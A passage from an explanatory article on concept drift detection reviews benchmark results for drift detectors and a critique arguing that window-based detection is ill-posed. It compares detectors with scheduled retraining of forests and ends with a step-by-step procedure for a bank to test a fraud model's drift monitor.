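- They remove some examples of one class, which is label shift.
- They give all examples of one class the label of another, which is real drift with P(X) fixed.

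Each change can be abrupt or gradual. The researchers tested 14 detectors on seven data sets, with 50 trials for each combination, alongside a Hoeffding tree that kept learning. To choose a detector's settings, they used the other six data sets, so no detector had an advantage from tuning on its own test data. The table shows average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for selected detectors under abrupt drift:

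| Detector | Inputs removed | Features reordered | Class made rarer | Class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| ABCD | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| GMA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Page–Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ABCD(X) | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

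SEED and STEPD were the most consistent detectors. SEED is a relative of ADWIN that makes fewer comparisons between windows. ABCD had fewer false alarms than either. ABCD(X), a version that monitors only the inputs, detected reordered features almost perfectly but never detected relabelling, which leaves the inputs unchanged. It also missed nearly all the changes in which half the inputs disappeared, although these can be detected without labels.

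Most of the scores are low, and some are no better than chance. The interval in which an alarm counts as correct covers about 5.5% of the stream on average. A detector that constantly raised alarms at random would therefore have a precision of about 5.5%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of about 0.10. GMA, which monitors a weighted average of errors, did much the same, with nearly perfect recall and a precision of 5% to 8%. DDM and Page–Hinkley often scored lower still.

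Under gradual drift, the interval is twice as long, so about 11% of random alarms would be correct. No detector's average precision exceeded this rate when the change consisted of removing inputs. An error-based detector may have had little to detect in this case, because virtual drift need not affect errors. Raising no alarm here counts as a failure in the benchmark, although a bank might prefer that result.

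The choice of classifier can matter as much as the choice of detector. Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the relabelling test on Electricity with five classifiers. Page–Hinkley scored 0.78 with one of them, a boosted ensemble, and at most 0.06 with the other four, although they concluded that the ranking of detectors stayed largely the same. A bank should therefore test a detector with the classifier it will monitor.

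The benchmark is also easier in some ways than monitoring a real stream, because labels arrive immediately and shuffling removes the correlation between neighbouring examples. False alarms could be more common on the same data in their original order.

### The window dilemma

*The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, February 2026) makes a more fundamental criticism. It argues that the drift a detector reports is a product of how the detector divides the data, and not necessarily of the process that generates them. A detector compares two sets of examples collected over time, rather than the distributions at two moments, and each set may mix several distributions.

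Their example is a stream of single numbers whose mean rises steadily. At time i, the numbers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and this mean:

$$\mu_i=\frac{i}{10}$$

The mean rises from 0 to 10 between time 0 and time 100, so the first and last distributions hardly overlap. A detector must split the 100 time steps at some point k and compare the two parts. If k is 50, the averages are about 2.5 and 7.5, and both parts are much more spread out than any single distribution in the stream. If k is 90, the newer part closely resembles the final distribution, but the older part mixes distributions with means from 0 to 9 and has an average of 4.5.

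The older part averages k/20 and the newer part averages (k + 100)/20, so the difference is 5 for every value of k, half of the true change. With abrupt drift, a split is accurate only if it falls exactly where the change happened.

Choosing the right window length similarly requires knowing how fast the stream will change. Khan and Sadaoui note that long windows can miss rapid changes and short ones can miss gradual changes.

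Gower-Winter and colleagues argue from this that drift detection is ill-posed. A detector is in effect a classifier that answers "drift" or "no drift", but in practice nobody has the true answers to check it against. Researchers instead cite better accuracy as evidence that a detector works, which Gower-Winter and colleagues call the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if correct detection improves accuracy, improved accuracy doesn't prove that the detection was correct. A correct alarm also doesn't show an operator where the change is or whether it matters.

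### Detectors against plain retraining

Gower-Winter and colleagues then tested whether detectors help prediction. They compared 22 methods on 11 real or semi-real streams, including Electricity, Forest Covertype and two INSECTS streams. Four detectors, DDM, ADWIN, D3 and IBDD, reset a naive Bayes classifier or a Hoeffding tree after each alarm. Other methods reset the same classifiers on a schedule, usually every 60 examples.

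The remaining methods were mostly forests. Besides the adaptive random forest (ARF), which has built-in drift detectors, they included an aggregated Mondrian forest, which learns from each example without any. Ordinary random forests retrained on a schedule, either on recent data only or on all past data. The table shows the accuracy of selected methods on four streams and the median rank across all 11, where 1 is best:

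| Method | Electricity | Forest Covertype | INSECTS, abrupt | Rialto | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8% | 91.4% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 22 |
| Hoeffding tree, never reset | 80.2% | 79.7% | 54.9% | 27.3% | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree, reset on schedule | 86.0% | 87.3% | 40.0% | 53.9% | 13 |
| Hoeffding tree with DDM | 86.1% | 85.3% | 60.5% | 41.5% | 9 |
| Hoeffding tree with D3 | 86.4% | 85.7% | 59.4% | 55.8% | 9 |
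| Adaptive random forest | 88.3% | 89.4% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 2 |
| Mondrian forest | 85.0% | 90.5% | 67.2% | 82.8% | 3 |
| Random forest, recent data | 81.9% | 78.1% | 69.8% | 80.3% | 4 |
| Random forest, all past data | 78.2% | 78.7% | 63.2% | 81.3% | 3 |

The Rialto dataset consists of photographs of buildings beside a bridge in Venice, taken in changing light. The type of classifier mattered more than whether it used a drift detector. Forests without a detector did far better than single trees with one, and nearly as well as adaptive random forest (ARF).

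ARF and the Mondrian forest also had an advantage because they learned from each example as it arrived. The ordinary forests retrained only every 50 examples on most streams and every 5,000 on Forest Covertype. When the researchers made ARF and the Mondrian forest update only as often as the ordinary forests, accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points for ARF and 4.7 for the Mondrian forest. ARF lost almost 20 points on Forest Covertype. One of the two ordinary forests then had the highest accuracy on every stream. Gower-Winter and colleagues ask what purpose a detector serves if keeping old data and retraining works best.

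### How far the argument goes

The logical point about accuracy is correct, and the results on Electricity and INSECTS support it. The experiment is weaker evidence against detectors, because it did not include an ordinary random forest that retrained after alarms. It therefore can't show whether a schedule is better than a detector for the same strong classifier. With the same classifier, detectors often did better than scheduled resets. With Hoeffding trees, DDM and D3 had a median rank of 9, compared with 13 for scheduled resets, and both beat scheduled resets by about 20 points on the INSECTS stream with known jumps. With naive Bayes, D3 and IBDD ranked above scheduled resets, but DDM and ADWIN ranked below them.

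Keeping all past data can also make a classifier less accurate when the posterior changes. On both Electricity and the abrupt INSECTS stream, the forest trained on recent data was more accurate than the one trained on everything. Suppose fraud among large payments in the payment stream rises from 10% to 30% after 100,000 payments. A classifier trained on all past data would not estimate a rate above 15% until a quarter of its large payments came from after the change. That would take more than 33,000 further payments, and the classifier would hold no large payments until then.

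The window dilemma is also a more limited problem than its name suggests. If nothing changes and the examples are independent, both parts of a window have the same distribution wherever it is split, so a well-calibrated test keeps its false-alarm rate. A poor split can hide a change or make it look smaller. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that a detector might well detect the steadily rising mean. A detector could also leave a gap between its windows and compare only the earliest and latest examples, which would bring the measured difference much closer to 10. DAWIDD needs no split, although its user must still decide which examples to include.

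Whether two periods have different distributions is a well-defined question, even if nobody can look up the answer for a particular bank, so "ill-posed" is too strong. Testers can check a detector on streams with known changes. These tests show how often the detector is wrong under controlled conditions, but they don't prove that a later alarm is correct. The main difficulty is making the test conditions similar enough to the bank's.

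Alarms also have uses that accuracy doesn't measure. An alarm can let someone repair faulty data before the classifier retrains on them, and monitoring the inputs can reveal some changes weeks before the fraud labels arrive. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept part of this, writing that detection is not pointless but that its current purpose is "misplaced". They want methods for explaining where and how a stream has changed.

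No one seems to have published a reply to the paper. The studies by Komorniczak and by Cerqueira and colleagues came out later in 2026 and don't cite it. Komorniczak's results support the criticism of accuracy as a measure. The benchmark with inserted changes shows that testers can measure detection directly, at least in shuffled data.

### A procedure for judging a monitor

A bank can combine these methods to test a monitor on its own records, with the classifier and settings it plans to use. It should choose the settings on data from one period and run the tests on data from another.

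1. **Run the monitor on streams without drift.** Shuffle past payments in whole weeks, so that the order within each week stays realistic but long-term trends disappear. Count the alarms over many such streams. To be 95% confident that the chance of a false alarm is below 1% per stream, the bank needs about 300 independent streams without a single alarm. Reshuffling the same few months gives weaker evidence than that.
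2. **Insert changes of each kind at random times.** Sample large payments more often to create virtual drift, and duplicate frauds to create label shift. For real drift with P(X) fixed, relabel two in nine genuine large payments as fraud, which raises their fraud rate from 10% to 30%. The method that Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues use to pair one period's inputs with another's rule can supply more natural changes. For a novel class, remove a known type of fraud from the training data and let it appear later.
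3. **Vary the size and speed of the changes.** Include the smallest change that would alter the bank's decisions, a harmless one such as a rise from 10% to 14%, and some gradual ones. Also change the inputs and the posterior together. Record missed changes, delays and wrong diagnoses separately for each kind.
4. **Release each label when it really arrived.** Keep missing labels missing. Measure the delay in days as well as in payments, and count the frauds that get through before the alarm.
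5. **Compare the alarms with a schedule.** Retrain the same classifier after each alarm in one run, and equally often at regular intervals in another, with the same number of labels. Add a run with alarms at random times. Compare the cost of wrong decisions instead of accuracy. If the monitor does no better than the schedule, the bank should retrain on the schedule and keep the monitor only if its alarms help investigators find faults or new kinds of fraud.
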